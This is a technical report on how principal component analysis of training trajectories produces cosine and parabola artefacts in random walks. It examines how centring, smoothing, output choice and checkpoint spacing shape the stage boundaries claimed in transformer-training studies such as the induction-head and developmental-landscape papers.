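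More steps give PCA more possible directions. Because the steps are perpendicular, any list of step-by-step changes in the score corresponds to a direction in space, as long as the squares of the changes add up to 1. The first component is the direction that gives the score the largest variance. Equal changes, which make a straight line, give a sum of squared scores of about *T*²/12. Half a cosine wave, which moves fastest in the middle of the run, gives about *T*²/π², roughly a fifth more and the most any curve can give. This curve appears even though the walk has no overall direction, because the first component combines all *T* steps with weights that make their contributions add up.

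The full result comes from the matrix *G* of dot products between states, whose eigenvectors are the score curves up to scale. Before centring, the dot product of *x*(*i*) and *x*(*j*) is the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of *i* and *j*. Let *v* be a score curve of the centred walk, so that its entries add up to zero, and define

*w*ᵢ = Σⱼ min(*i*, *j*) *v*ⱼ.

Going from *i* to *i* + 1 raises min(*i*, *j*) by one for every *j* greater than *i* and leaves it alone otherwise. So *w* changes by the sum of all later entries of *v*, and from one step to the next that change itself drops by *v*ᵢ. Centring only subtracts a constant from *w*, so the eigenvector equation makes *w* equal to μ*v* plus a constant. Therefore

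μ(*v*ᵢ₊₁ − 2*v*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ₋₁) = −*v*ᵢ.

The curve bends towards zero in proportion to its distance from zero, as sines and cosines do. The conditions at the two ends select the cosines. At the end of the run there are no later entries to add up, so the curve is flat there. At the start the sum covers every entry, which centring has made zero, so the curve is flat there too. The solutions are

*v*ₖ(*t*) ∝ cos(*k*π(*t* − ½)/*T*), with μₖ = 1/(2 − 2cos(*k*π/*T*)) ≈ *T*²/(π²*k*²).

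For a long run the ½ is negligible, which leaves cos(*k*π*t*/*T*). The eigenvalues add up to the trace of the centred matrix, (*T*² − 1)/6. Dividing by this gives the explained variance of component *k*:

6/(π²*k*²).

The first three components therefore explain 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, or 83% together. A plot of the first two or three scores would look like a successful reduction to a few dimensions, even though the motion is random.

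Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, reached the same result by another route, apparently without knowing of Hess's papers. They noted that the matrix that turns positions into steps has the same entries along each diagonal. For long walks, such a matrix behaves like a circulant matrix, in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above. The eigenvectors of circulant matrices are waves. Their paper first divides by the trace of the uncentred matrix, which would make the shares of variance add up to a third, and then rescales them to add up to 1. In a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the differences from the predicted curves were mostly thinner than the plotted lines.

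The steps can have any distribution with a mean of zero and finite variance, as long as the noise spreads over many more directions than there are steps. Momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one, shifts some variance towards the leading components in a finite walk but makes no difference in the limit. Palma and Pierdominici-Sottile point out that if the coordinates are uncorrelated, the space only needs many dimensions, and the number of steps can exceed the number of dimensions.

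### The parabola and its relatives

The amplitude of each cosine is proportional to 1/*k*. If the first score is *s*₁ = *a* cos(π*t*/*T*), the second is *s*₂ = (*a*/2) cos(2π*t*/*T*), and the identity cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1 gives

*s*₂ = *s*₁²/*a* − *a*/2.

So a plot of the second score against the first is a parabola, and the walk reaches its turning point at *t* = *T*/2. The third score turns at *T*/3 and 2*T*/3. Plotting it against the first score gives an S-shaped cubic, and plotting it against the second gives a curve that crosses itself once. These are all Lissajous curves, which a point traces when its horizontal and vertical coordinates oscillate at different fixed frequencies.

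These turning times assume that the steps have the same typical length throughout. If the length changes, the curves have the same number of turns, but at different times. For a walk whose steps are twice as long in the first half as in the second, solving the corresponding equation puts the turn of the second score at 36% of the run, when the walk has made 57% of its total squared movement. So in a system that slows down, as most training runs do, a turn away from the halfway point isn't evidence against random motion.

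### Centring

Some analysts measure every state from the starting point instead of subtracting the mean. This changes one step of the derivation, where the entries of *v* no longer have to add up to zero and the score curve starts at zero instead of starting flat. The curve still ends flat, which gives sine waves with an odd number of quarter periods.

| | Centred | Uncentred |
|---|---|---|
| Score *k* | cos(*k*π*t*/*T*) | sin((2*k* − 1)π*t*/2*T*) |
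| Explained share | 6/(π²*k*²) | 8/(π²(2*k* − 1)²) |
| First three shares | 61%, 15%, 7% | 81%, 9%, 3% |
| Turn of score 2 | *T*/2 | *T*/3 |
| Turns of score 3 | *T*/3, 2*T*/3 | *T*/5, 3*T*/5 |

Without centring, the shares are fractions of the squared distance from the start, which includes the distance between the start and the average state. For the same random walk, leaving out centring raises the leading share by 20 percentage points and makes the second score turn a sixth of the run earlier. Comparing a trajectory with random motion therefore requires a baseline that treats centring the same way as the analysis.

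### Restoring forces and drift

Neither a protein nor a network in training diffuses freely. Something usually pulls it back towards a minimum, or pushes it steadily in one direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein modelled the first case with a discrete Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk in a bowl:

*x*(*t*) = (1 − α)*x*(*t* − 1) + ξₜ.

At each step the point loses a fraction α of its distance from the minimum and takes a random step. With α = 0 this is the free walk, and with α = 1 each state is independent of the last. The score curves are still waves, but the variance along component *k* is now roughly proportional to

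1/[α² + (1 − α)(π*k*/*T*)²].

When the run is much shorter than 1/α steps, the second term dominates and each component has the same share of the variance as in the free walk. When the run is much longer, the leading components all have nearly the same variance, as expected for a bowl that is equally steep in every direction.

A nearby minimum is thus not enough to remove the cosines. A point that starts at the minimum moves away like a free walker until it is 1/√(α(2 − α)) step lengths out, which takes about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps. For α = 0.001, it is 22 step lengths out after about 500 steps. The point then wanders around a sphere of that radius, and in a space of very many dimensions it practically never returns to the centre. In simulations of 1,000 steps, the Lissajous curves were intact at α = 0.0001, began to deviate visibly at α = 0.001 and were unrecognisable at α = 0.1. If the bowl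 is steep in some directions and shallow in others, the shallow directions dominate the leading components, and the walk in those directions is still nearly free.

Palma and Pierdominici-Sottile tested what this means for proteins. One of their models had 100 independent coordinates on identical springs. The average spread of a coordinate over many runs reached its equilibrium value after about 250 steps, and they ran the model for 1,000. PCA of a single run still produced a few directions of large fluctuation and many that looked nearly constrained, although all directions were physically the same. They report similar behaviour in simulations of serum albumin and lysozyme. To avoid this, they joined many independent runs before applying PCA, because a chance correlation in one run is unlikely to recur in the next. For each protein they produced 100 runs of 10 nanoseconds each.

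Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that in a long random walk with constant drift, the first component follows the direction of drift and the others behave as if there were no drift. The first score is then a straight line in time. The second score has to be uncorrelated with the first, and a full cosine wave already is, so the second score keeps that shape and still turns at *T*/2. Plotted against the first score, it makes a U whose ends flatten and turn outward, instead of a parabola. A system can therefore move steadily in one direction and at random in all the others, and still show a clear reversal halfway through that corresponds to no event.

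### The weights of trained networks

Researchers plotted neural network parameters this way before they knew about the cosines. The blogger hardmath123 (2020) recounts in *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* that Eliana Lorch, in a 2016 paper, found oscillations and even Lissajous curves in such plots and had trouble explaining them.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared two training runs with their theory. In the first, they trained a linear model for 10,000 steps to classify the small images in CIFAR-10. In the second, they trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps on the much larger ImageNet dataset. They recorded the parameters at every step for 1,500 steps at the beginning, middle and end of training, and every 100 steps throughout. For ResNet they first projected the parameters onto 30,000 random directions to make PCA feasible.

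In the middle of training, ResNet's curves looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The shares of variance also matched, except that the first component had more than its predicted share, particularly at the end of training. The parabola turned slightly outward at its edges, as it would if the walk had drift. The linear model behaved more like a random walk in a bowl, with its higher components becoming noisy late in training. Over all of training, both models resembled a random walk whose steps shrink exponentially.

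Training did improve ResNet, which by the end classified 71% of unseen images correctly. But the useful changes and the noise affected the same parameters, and they can hardly be told apart in the leading score curves.

In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) applied uncentred PCA to the training trajectory of a transformer with 51 million parameters. Xu trained it for 10,000 steps on short children's stories mixed with a memory task, saved the parameters every 200 steps, and repeated the run with a second random seed. In each of the model's eight blocks, the first component accounted for 78 to 81% of the squared distance from the starting parameters. Xu calls this direction the backbone and describes the trajectory as overwhelmingly one-dimensional.

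The uncentred random walk gives 81%, so the share alone is not evidence of a backbone. Motion in a straight line would give 100%. Centring subtracts the same vector from every state, which leaves the changes between states as they were, so Xu is mistaken to avoid it on the grounds that it would remove the steady drift.

Xu's further evidence varies in strength. Early in one run, the change in parameters over 200 steps had a cosine of 0.15 to 0.32 with the backbone, compared with about 0.01 for a random direction. But Xu computed the backbone by applying PCA to those same changes. If there are 50 changes, all perpendicular to each other, their squared cosines with any direction they span add up to 1, so a typical cosine is 0.14. The early values are up to about twice that chance level, whereas the comparison with 0.01 suggests a factor of 20 to 30.

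A comparison between two parts of the run shows more convincingly that some direction of movement persisted. The leading direction of the first 4,000 steps had a cosine of 0.32 with that of the remaining 6,000, whereas the leading directions of two stretches of a random walk in 25 million dimensions would have a cosine close to zero. When Xu replaced AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates according to its recent gradients, with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the path became nearly straight, which independent steps could not produce.

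### Smoothness without a random walk

Cosines also appear in data that do not come from random walks. Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) identified two common properties that produce them. One is smoothness, meaning that neighbouring moments or places have similar values. The other is a pattern that recurs with a shift, such as a brief burst of activity that comes earlier in some brain cells than in others. The principal components of such data can oscillate even when the data contain no oscillation.

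hardmath123 gives an intuitive reason. If the similarity of two states depends only on the time between them, each row of *G* is the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are approximately sine waves. This isn't quite true of a random walk, whose ends lie further from the mean than its middle (the squared distance is about *T*/3 at the ends and *T*/12 halfway). It describes slow, steady fluctuations well. The pattern extends to space: the same post recalls an atlas of human genetic variation from 1994 that found periodic effects, which later work traced to PCA.

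In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) conclude that very different data sets can have similar components, so the components reveal little about what produced them. They discuss more flexible methods, but these can also mislead. For example, jPCA, which looks for rotations in the activity of brain cells, has found rotations in data that had none.

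Shinn also warned that ordinary cross-validation does not catch phantom oscillations, and proposed procedures that do. Cross-validation checks whether components found in one part of the data also describe the rest. If all of the data are equally smooth, the components can pass this check because of the smoothness alone. A useful control has to be as smooth as the real data and random in every other respect.

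### Building a control for training runs

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob brought the problem to a wider audience of AI researchers in a forum post, *The purposeful drunkard* (2025). Vaintrob plotted random walks in more and more dimensions. In 5 dimensions the first two scores still looked random, but by 500 dimensions the plotted path moved steadily from left to right while going down and then up. Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery had earlier seen similar curves while studying a program that perturbs a trained network's parameters with random noise, and had concluded that the program must be drifting in some hidden direction. Vaintrob realised only later that a random walk would have looked much the same.

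The post calls the random walk the null hypothesis for any process with memory, which seems right. But ResNet is a counterexample to its further claim that a learning process that looks like a random walk isn't learning.

One commenter warned against dismissing every Lissajous-like curve. The commenter argued that if a process develops in stages, the first component tends to act as a "developmental clock", and the second score turns near the midpoint of development even when that is far from the midpoint in time. The commenter had only partly proved this and advised treating it with caution. The walk with unequal steps has no stages, but its second score also turns closer to the midpoint of its movement than to the midpoint of the run. Both accounts therefore predict a turn that follows the pace of change.

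Another commenter proposed a permutation test, in which one shuffles the data many times, runs PCA on each shuffled version, and checks whether the real eigenvalues stand out. Shuffling whole states wouldn't change the PCA result, because PCA ignores their order. Shuffling each coordinate separately destroys the smoothness, so a random walk would easily pass the test.

Randomising the steps suits the question better. This method multiplies each change between successive checkpoints by +1 or −1 at random, adds the changes up again and repeats the PCA. This keeps the length of every step, and with it any slowing down, but removes persistent direction. It also takes little compute, because it needs only the dot products between the original steps. If the randomised runs turn at about the same times as the real one, the step lengths are enough to explain the turns.

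## From atom positions to concatenated model outputs, 2022 to 2024

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied PCA to the parameters of their networks, as Xu did later. Tracking learning through parameters is awkward because networks with different parameters can compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, together with all their connections, changes a network's position in parameter space but not its outputs. Function space avoids this problem by representing a network by its outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

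In the 2022 paper *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues used PCA in function space to follow transformers through training. They noted that mathematicians sometimes treat a function as an infinitely long list of its values, and that a sample of those values can stand in for the whole list.

### Losses on 10,000 tokens

The researchers, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, were studying in-context learning, a model's ability to predict a text better as it sees more of it. They measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. To see how the models' predictions changed more generally, they used a three-step procedure:

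1. Take 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each and pick one position at random in each text. Keep the same texts and positions throughout.
2. Run every saved snapshot of every model on these texts and record its loss at the chosen positions. This gives 10,000 numbers per snapshot.
3. Stack the lists from all the models in a series into one matrix, apply PCA, and plot the first two scores as a separate curve for each model.

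One series had 12 small models with one to six layers and 200 snapshots each, so its matrix had 2,400 rows. The "full-scale" series had six models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, with only 14 or 15 snapshots each. The components are computed from a whole series at once, so unlike those of a single run, they also reflect differences between models.

Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (1 to 3 billion for the small models). In-context learning rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss for natural logarithms. In the same window, the PCA curve turned sharply and induction heads formed. Induction heads are attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between positions in the text. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of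 whatever followed it.

During the window, for example, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, because the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Such improvements and declines partly cancel in the average loss, which shows only a small bump. PCA uses squared distances, so an increase in one token's loss and a decrease in another's both count as movement.

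Olsson and colleagues chose the window from the in-context learning measure, not from the PCA plot, so the turn in the plot could have fallen outside it. The one-layer model is a useful control because it was trained on the same data in the same order but can't form induction heads, and its curve did not turn. The training schedule is also an unlikely cause. The small models' learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens and stopped rising inside their window, but the one-layer model had the same schedule.

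Two experiments link the change to induction heads more directly. In the first, the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form such heads. In-context learning then appeared in the one-layer model and came earlier in the two-layer one. In the second, they took the change in the 10,000 losses over the window as a direction in function space, then removed one attention head at a time from the small models and measured how the losses moved along that direction. Removing an induction head partly reversed the change. These experiments provide good evidence, independent of the curve's shape, that the turn corresponds to a real event.

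### The outputs of a single run

Neuroscientists commonly used trajectory PCA well before it was applied to transformers. In their work, a state is the activity of many nerve cells at one moment, as in the recordings during decision-making that Briggman, Abarbanel and Kristan published in 2005.

In the first version of their paper, from February 2024, Hoogland and colleagues credit Olsson and colleagues with bringing trajectory PCA to transformers. They applied it to one run at a time and used the outputs themselves instead of the losses. If a network with parameters *w* gives *m* numbers *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) for an input *x*, its state at step *t* is

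*a*(*t*) = (*f*<sub>w(t)</sub>(*x*₁), …, *f*<sub>w(t)</sub>(*x*ₙ)),

a vector of *mn* numbers. The construction runs as follows:

1. Choose *n* inputs and keep them fixed.
2. At each checkpoint, run the network on all of them and join the outputs end to end into the vector *a*(*t*).
3. Make these vectors the columns of the data matrix and apply PCA.
4. Keep the first three components, which leaves three scores per checkpoint.
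5. Smooth each score curve with a Gaussian kernel.

The kernel replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. A score *d* time units away gets a weight proportional to exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where σ is the kernel's width. The three smoothed scores together trace the developmental trajectory. Hoogland and colleagues then plotted the scores in pairs and looked for cusps and vertices in the resulting plane curves.

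They did this for two kinds of transformer. One was a language model, which predicted the next token of ordinary text. The other was a regression model, which received up to eight examples of a linear rule, each with four input numbers and one noisy output number. The rule changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to infer it from the earlier examples to predict the next output.

| | Language model | Regression model |
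|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3,355,016 | 51,717 |
| Training steps | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Sequences per step | 100 | 256 |
| Evenly spaced checkpoints | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Inputs for PCA | 10,000 tokens, each from a different sequence | 1,024 sequences |
| Numbers per checkpoint | 10,000 | 81,920 |
| Kernel width σ | 50, rising to 160 | 15, rising to 60 |
| Explained variance | 56%, 15%, 7% | 65%, 8%, 5% |

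In both cases the three components leave out 22% of the variance. The language model's shares are close to those of a centred random walk (61%, 15% and 7%), so they are not evidence that its training was unusually simple.

For the language model, each of the 10,000 numbers in a vector is a single logit, apparently that of the token that came next in the text. For the regression model, the vectors contain the network's full output. The network encodes a sequence as 16 positions with five numbers each and returns 80 numbers in the same layout, but only eight of these are predictions. The other 72 do not directly affect the loss, but they still change during training because they depend on the same parameters. PCA gives every coordinate equal weight, so a turn in the regression curves could come largely from these 72 outputs, which make up nine tenths of the coordinates.

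### Logits, losses and probabilities

Olsson and colleagues used losses and Hoogland and colleagues used logits. The two are closely related: if *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* and *y* is the correct token, the loss is

−*z*<sub>y</sub> + ln Σᵢ exp(*z*ᵢ).

Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the loss nor the probabilities, but it moves the model in logit space. So when the logit of the correct token rises, that token may have become more probable, or all the logits may have risen together. Subtracting the average logit at each position would remove this ambiguity, but it requires recording the logits for the whole vocabulary.

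Losses have no such offset, but they leave out other information. A model can redistribute probability among the wrong tokens without changing its loss. In regression, a prediction that is 0.5 too low has the same squared error as one that is 0.5 too high. If a prediction rises steadily from one to the other, its error falls to zero and then rises again, so the loss trajectory has a turn that the output trajectory lacks.

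PCA on probabilities gives the most weight to tokens that already have a high probability. Raising a token from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50 changes its probability by 0.02 and lowers its loss by 4.6. Raising another from 50% to 90% changes its probability by 0.4 and lowers its loss by 0.59. Because PCA squares these changes, the second token counts about 400 times as much as the first when PCA is run on probabilities, but about 1/60 as much when it is run on losses.

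The choice can determine whether a path has a corner. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the wrong one always has a logit of zero. The correct token's logit rises steadily from −6 to 6 on input A and from −2 to 10 on input B.

| Share of training | Logits (A, B) | Probabilities (A, B) | Losses (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6, −2 | 0.00, 0.12 | 6.00, 2.13 |
| 1/3 | −2, 2 | 0.12, 0.88 | 2.13, 0.13 |
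| 2/3 | 2, 6 | 0.88, 1.00 | 0.13, 0.00 |
| 1 | 6, 10 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |

The path in logits is a straight line with a single component. In probabilities, the model seems to learn B before A, and the path has a rounded corner about a third of the way through. The path in losses has a milder bend. All three columns describe the same run, so "two stages" describes its probabilities well but not its logits. Repeating the PCA with each kind of output would show which turns in a real run depend on the choice of output.

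### How smoothing changes a corner

Hoogland and colleagues looked for geometric features that depend on how fast a curve changes direction. Neighbouring checkpoints differ partly through noise, which would obscure these features in the raw scores. The scores therefore need some smoothing, but the smoothing kernel also alters the curve's shape.

Smoothing with a Gaussian kernel rounds off the corner of a path that runs straight at constant speed, turns a right angle and continues straight. At the middle of the bend, the circle that best fits the curve has a radius of about 0.89 times the distance the path covers in one kernel width. The radius therefore depends on the kernel and the network's speed, and gives no further information about what the network learned.

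The paper gives its kernel widths without a unit. For the regression model, the unit can't be training steps, because the checkpoints are 100 steps apart and a width of 15 steps would leave the curve practically unchanged. If the unit is checkpoints, the regression kernel is between 1,500 and 6,000 steps wide, whereas the first regression stage that Hoogland and colleagues report lasted only 1,000 steps. For the language model, widths of 50 and 160 checkpoints would be 500 and 1,600 steps if the PCA used every checkpoint, or ten times that if it used one checkpoint in ten, as most of the paper's analyses of that model did. A kernel 16,000 steps wide would blur together several of the stages it was meant to separate.

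Hoogland and colleagues recognised that smoothing could create features, and interpreted only those that appear in all three pairs of scores at once. This helps against noise in a single score but less against rounding, because the three plots show the same smoothed curve from different angles, and a rounded corner will usually appear in all of them at nearly the same time.

### How checkpoint spacing creates corners

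Sparse checkpoints cause the opposite problem by making gradual bends look sharp. For the full-scale models, Olsson and colleagues saved a checkpoint each time the number of steps doubled, from step 32 to step 131,072, plus one or two at the end. The models had seen 2.15 billion tokens at step 2,048, at least 4.3 billion at the next checkpoint, and at least 8.6 billion at the one after that. So at most one checkpoint fell between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, where the curves turned. If straight lines connect the checkpoints, any turn within that range appears as a single corner, however gradual it was. Olsson and colleagues warned that having so few checkpoints makes the shapes of these curves harder to judge.

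Doubling the interval between snapshots can also put a corner at the wrong time. Suppose a network changes direction 70% of the way through training, and the last two snapshots are at 50% and 100%. The plotted path turns at 50%, although the network did not change direction until 70%. A kernel that spans a fixed number of checkpoints distorts the path further, because it averages over a few steps early in training and many thousands later.

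Hoogland and colleagues found a rounded bend where Olsson and colleagues had found a sharp point, and attributed the difference to the small number of checkpoints in the earlier work. That explanation fits the full-scale models but is less convincing for the small ones, which had a snapshot about every 50 million tokens and therefore about 40 between 1 and 3 billion tokens. Smoothing could also explain the difference, since it would have rounded even a sharp corner. Comparing the unsmoothed scores at the same checkpoint spacing would help to decide between the two explanations.

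### A network that learns one output at a time

A toy case shows what trajectory PCA does with a training run that really has stages. A network has two outputs, A and B, which both start at 0. A rises steadily to 1 during the first half of training, and B does the same during the second half. The path of (A, B) goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1).

With many evenly spaced checkpoints, the average state is (0.75, 0.25). Each output has a variance of 5/48, and their covariance is 3/48. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 8/48 and 2/48, so the first component explains 80% of the variance and the second explains 20%. The first component is proportional to (1, 1), and its score rises linearly throughout. The second is proportional to (1, −1), and its score rises while the network learns A, peaks at the boundary, and falls while the network learns B.

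A random walk gives almost the same picture, so the picture alone does not establish the reading that people hope for. The path's corners are the same three points used earlier to illustrate a walk with two perpendicular steps, and a longer walk also turns halfway. Both scores of the toy network have a cosine content of 0.99, so Hess's test would flag this perfectly staged run as possible diffusion.

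The turning point of the second score does not distinguish the two accounts, even when the boundary moves. If the network finishes learning A after a quarter of training, its second score turns at 25%, while a random walk with equal steps still turns at 50%. But the network now moves three times as fast in the first quarter as it does afterwards, so the fairer comparison is with a high-dimensional random walk whose steps shrink in the same way. Solving the equation for unequal steps shows that this walk also turns at 25%.

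| Toy network | Explained variance | Turn of its second score | Turn for a walk with equal steps | Turn for a walk with the network's step lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 50%, equal changes | 80%, 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Boundary at 25%, equal changes | 79%, 21% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Boundary at 50%, B changes twice as far | 88%, 12% | 50% | 50% | 64% |

In the last row, B rises to 2 instead of 1. The network still turns at its boundary, while the random walk with matching step lengths turns later, after covering about half its total path length. The time of a turn can therefore be evidence against random motion, but only if the amounts of change before and after the boundary clearly differ.

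With a third output, the turns in the scores no longer always match the stage boundaries. Suppose the network learns A, B and C in successive thirds of training. The components then explain 77%, 15% and 8% of the variance. The second is proportional to (1, 0, −1), so its score rises during the first stage, stays flat during the second and falls during the third. After smoothing, the flat stretch peaks gently at 50% of training, when the network is halfway through learning B and there is no boundary. The third component is proportional to (1, −1, 1), and its score turns at the boundaries, one third and two thirds of the way through training, which is also when the third score of a random walk turns.

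### Equilibrium and one-way change

Much of the original method carries over from proteins to networks. Atoms in the same part of a protein tend to move together, and outputs that depend on the same skill tend to change together, so a few components can summarise thousands of coordinates in both cases. Frames do not need to be aligned in function space, because an output on a fixed input means the same thing at every checkpoint. The nearest equivalent of a molecule's drift is an offset shared by all the logits.

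The physical interpretation of PCA does not apply to training, because it depends on equilibrium. A training run goes through each part of its path once, so the number of checkpoints in a region shows only how slowly the network was changing there. An output may have low variance because the network learned it before the first checkpoint or never learned it.

Running a protein simulation for longer refines the estimate of a subspace that already exists, whereas training a network for longer adds new states or more copies of the last one. If the toy network trains for twice as long but learns nothing after B, the path keeps its shape, but the explained variance of its first component rises from 80% to 88%. The researcher chooses the inputs as well as the length of the run, and a set of texts with many repeated names would give induction heads a larger part in the components than a set with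 few.

A standard check in protein research compares the leading components from the two halves of a record. The toy network fails this check because it moves only along A in the first half of its training and only along B in the second. The leading components have zero overlap, although the record is complete and contains no noise. In a protein at equilibrium, disagreement between the halves suggests too little sampling, but a run with two distinct stages should produce it even with complete sampling.

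Hoogland and colleagues took the name of their method from molecular dynamics, but their guiding analogy came from embryology. In 1957 the biologist Conrad Waddington described a developing cell as moving down a landscape towards its final form. Training resembles this process more than it resembles a system at equilibrium, because cells also develop in one direction. The natural check is therefore to compare several individuals at the same age, which for networks means repeating the run from different random starting points. Hoogland and colleagues had five such runs for the regression model and one for the language model.

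## How turning points, cusps and vertices are read as stage boundaries

The smoothed scores trace a curve through three dimensions, and dividing training into stages requires deciding which points on that curve count as boundaries. The simplest candidate is a turning point in a score curve, but it can move when the analysis includes later states, as in the worked example near the start of this report. Hoogland and colleagues looked mainly at the curvature of the plane curves traced by pairs of scores.

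Rotating the axes does not change the curvature of a plane curve, which is the advantage of using bending to mark stage boundaries. In the worked example, the point traces a parabola that bends most sharply at time 3, and adding the sixth state does not move the sharpest bend. The advantage shrinks with more than two dimensions, because new data can also tilt the plane onto which the curve is projected. The sharpest bend also does not have to mark an event, since the point in the example has constant acceleration.

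### Contact, circles and vertices

Hoogland and colleagues cite a neuroscience thesis for their geometric features, *The shape of the PCA trajectories and the population neural coding* (Jimenez Rodriguez, 2019). Jimenez Rodriguez studied recordings from the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, made as rats began to move. He uses "form" to mean local features of a trajectory, such as sharp points and flat stretches.

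The order of contact measures how closely a curve follows another shape at a point. If the shape is given by the equation *F* = *c* and the curve by γ(*t*), the contact at *t*₀ has order *k* when *F*(γ(*t*)) − *c* and its first *k* − 1 derivatives are zero there but the *k*th derivative is not. A curve that crosses a line without being tangent to it has contact of order 1 with that line, and a curve usually has contact of order 2 with its tangent. A circle can follow the curve more closely because it has three adjustable numbers, two for its centre and one for its radius. The circle that best fits the curve at a point is called the osculating circle. It usually has contact of order 3, and its radius is 1 divided by the curvature.

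A vertex is a point where the contact with the osculating circle has order 4 or more. Hoogland and colleagues illustrate it with the curve γ(*t*) = (*t*, 1 − *t*²), an upside-down parabola. Its squared distance from the point (0, ½) is

*t*² + (½ − *t*²)² = ¼ + *t*⁴.

At *t* = 0 the first three derivatives are zero and the fourth is 24. The parabola therefore has contact of order 4 with the circle of radius ½ around (0, ½), and *t* = 0 is a vertex. With any other centre (0, *c*), the squared distance includes the term (2*c* − 1)*t*², and the contact drops to order 2. (The paper later gives the centre as (0, 1), a misprint, since that point is on the curve itself.)

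Vertices can also be calculated directly. Falqueto, Nuño Ballesteros and Oset Sinha (2026), in *On isotropic points and contact invariants of curves*, count contact in the same way and give the condition for a curve (*x*(*t*), *y*(*t*)):

(*x*′² + *y*′²)(*x*′*y*‴ − *x*‴*y*′) + 3(*x*′*x*″ + *y*′*y*″)(*x*″*y*′ − *x*′*y*″) = 0.

For the parabola, the left side is 24*t*, so the only vertex is at *t* = 0. The formula contains third derivatives, which magnify noise, so it is hard to use on real scores without heavy smoothing.

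Hoogland and colleagues found vertices by eye, with two aids. They drew the osculating circles at many points along each curve. Near a vertex, neighbouring circles almost coincide, so they stand out as a dark band. They also drew the evolute, the curve traced by the centres of the circles. For the parabola it is

(−4*t*³, ½ − 3*t*²).

The evolute rises to (0, ½), stops there and goes back down, forming a cusp that points at the vertex. In general, the cusps of an evolute mark the vertices of the original curve.

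A vertex can occur where a curve is flattest as well as where it turns sharply. Uribe-Vargas's *On Vertices, Focal Curvatures and Differential Geometry of Space Curves* gives the example of an ellipse, which has four vertices, two at its most sharply curved ends and two in the middle of its flattest stretches. A classical theorem guarantees at least four vertices on any smooth closed convex curve, so vertices are not rare.

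A free random walk also produces a vertex, because its first two principal component scores trace a parabola that turns halfway through the run. An analyst should therefore expect one vertex in a plot of these scores even if the run has no distinct stages.

### Cusps, and sharp points that come from projection

A cusp is a sharp point where a curve slows to a stop and reverses. The standard example is (*t*², *t*³). As *t* goes from negative to positive, the first coordinate falls to zero and rises again while the second keeps rising.

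A plot can have a cusp even though the system never stopped. The space curve (*t*, *t*², *t*³) is smooth and its speed is never zero, but a plot of its second and third coordinates has a cusp at *t* = 0. At that moment the motion is entirely along the first coordinate, which the plot leaves out.

In the recordings that Jimenez Rodriguez studied, a sharp turn in a trajectory depended mostly on how the activity of different cells overlapped in time, and usually did not come from an equally sharp change in any one cell. Likewise, a sharp point in a network's score plot need not mean that any single output changed abruptly.

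### Forms

To guard against smoothing artefacts, Hoogland and colleagues looked for what they call a form, which consists of a training step *t*₀ and a point *Q* = (*q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃) in the space of the three components. At step *t*₀, each of the three plots must have either a cusp at the corresponding two coordinates of *Q* or a vertex whose osculating circle is centred there. In the regression model, for example, one form combined a cusp in the plot of scores 1 and 2 with vertices in the other two plots.

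*Q* lies in function space, so it specifies an output for each of the fixed inputs. A form therefore marks a time in training and also gives a candidate for a function that the network was approaching or circling at that time. Inspecting the form's largest outputs can show what kind of behaviour it describes.

The form potential is the squared distance from the network's current outputs to *Q*:

*E*(*t*) = ‖*a*(*t*) − *Q*‖².

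If *Q* were the correct answer and training used squared error, this would be the loss, up to a constant factor. Contact of order 4 means the first three derivatives of *E* are zero at *t*₀. An ordinary minimum rises like *t*², while this one rises like *t*⁴, so its bottom is much flatter. Hoogland and colleagues plotted the potentials for their forms and took the flat bottoms as evidence that the forms were real. They calculated these distances from the unsmoothed outputs but used the smoothed curve to locate *Q*.

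### A boundary while the loss keeps falling

The motivation came from biology, where the mathematician René Thom linked the milestones in Waddington's landscape to singularities, places where the local shape of the governing surface is degenerate. In the standard version of this picture, a system moves from one critical point, where the slope is zero, to the next. If the governing surface is the loss, the loss curve should show a plateau at each boundary.

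The language model's loss curve has no clear plateaus, and Hoogland and colleagues did not expect the standard picture to fit neural networks in general. Their working hypothesis is that at a boundary, part of the model is at a critical point for part of the data. They explain this with a toy model. Divide the inputs into a group *J* and the rest. For the inputs in *J* there is a heuristic, a set of outputs that isn't correct but is easy for the network to move towards. The network's error on *J* has two parts, its distance from the heuristic and the heuristic's distance from the truth. If the available parameter changes mainly reduce the distance from the heuristic, the gradient of the loss is approximately the gradient of

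*E* + *S*,

where *E* is the squared distance from the heuristic on *J*, and *S* is the squared error on all the other inputs. *E* falls quickly and reaches a minimum, while *S* continues to fall slowly. The total loss therefore has no plateau when the network finishes with the heuristic.

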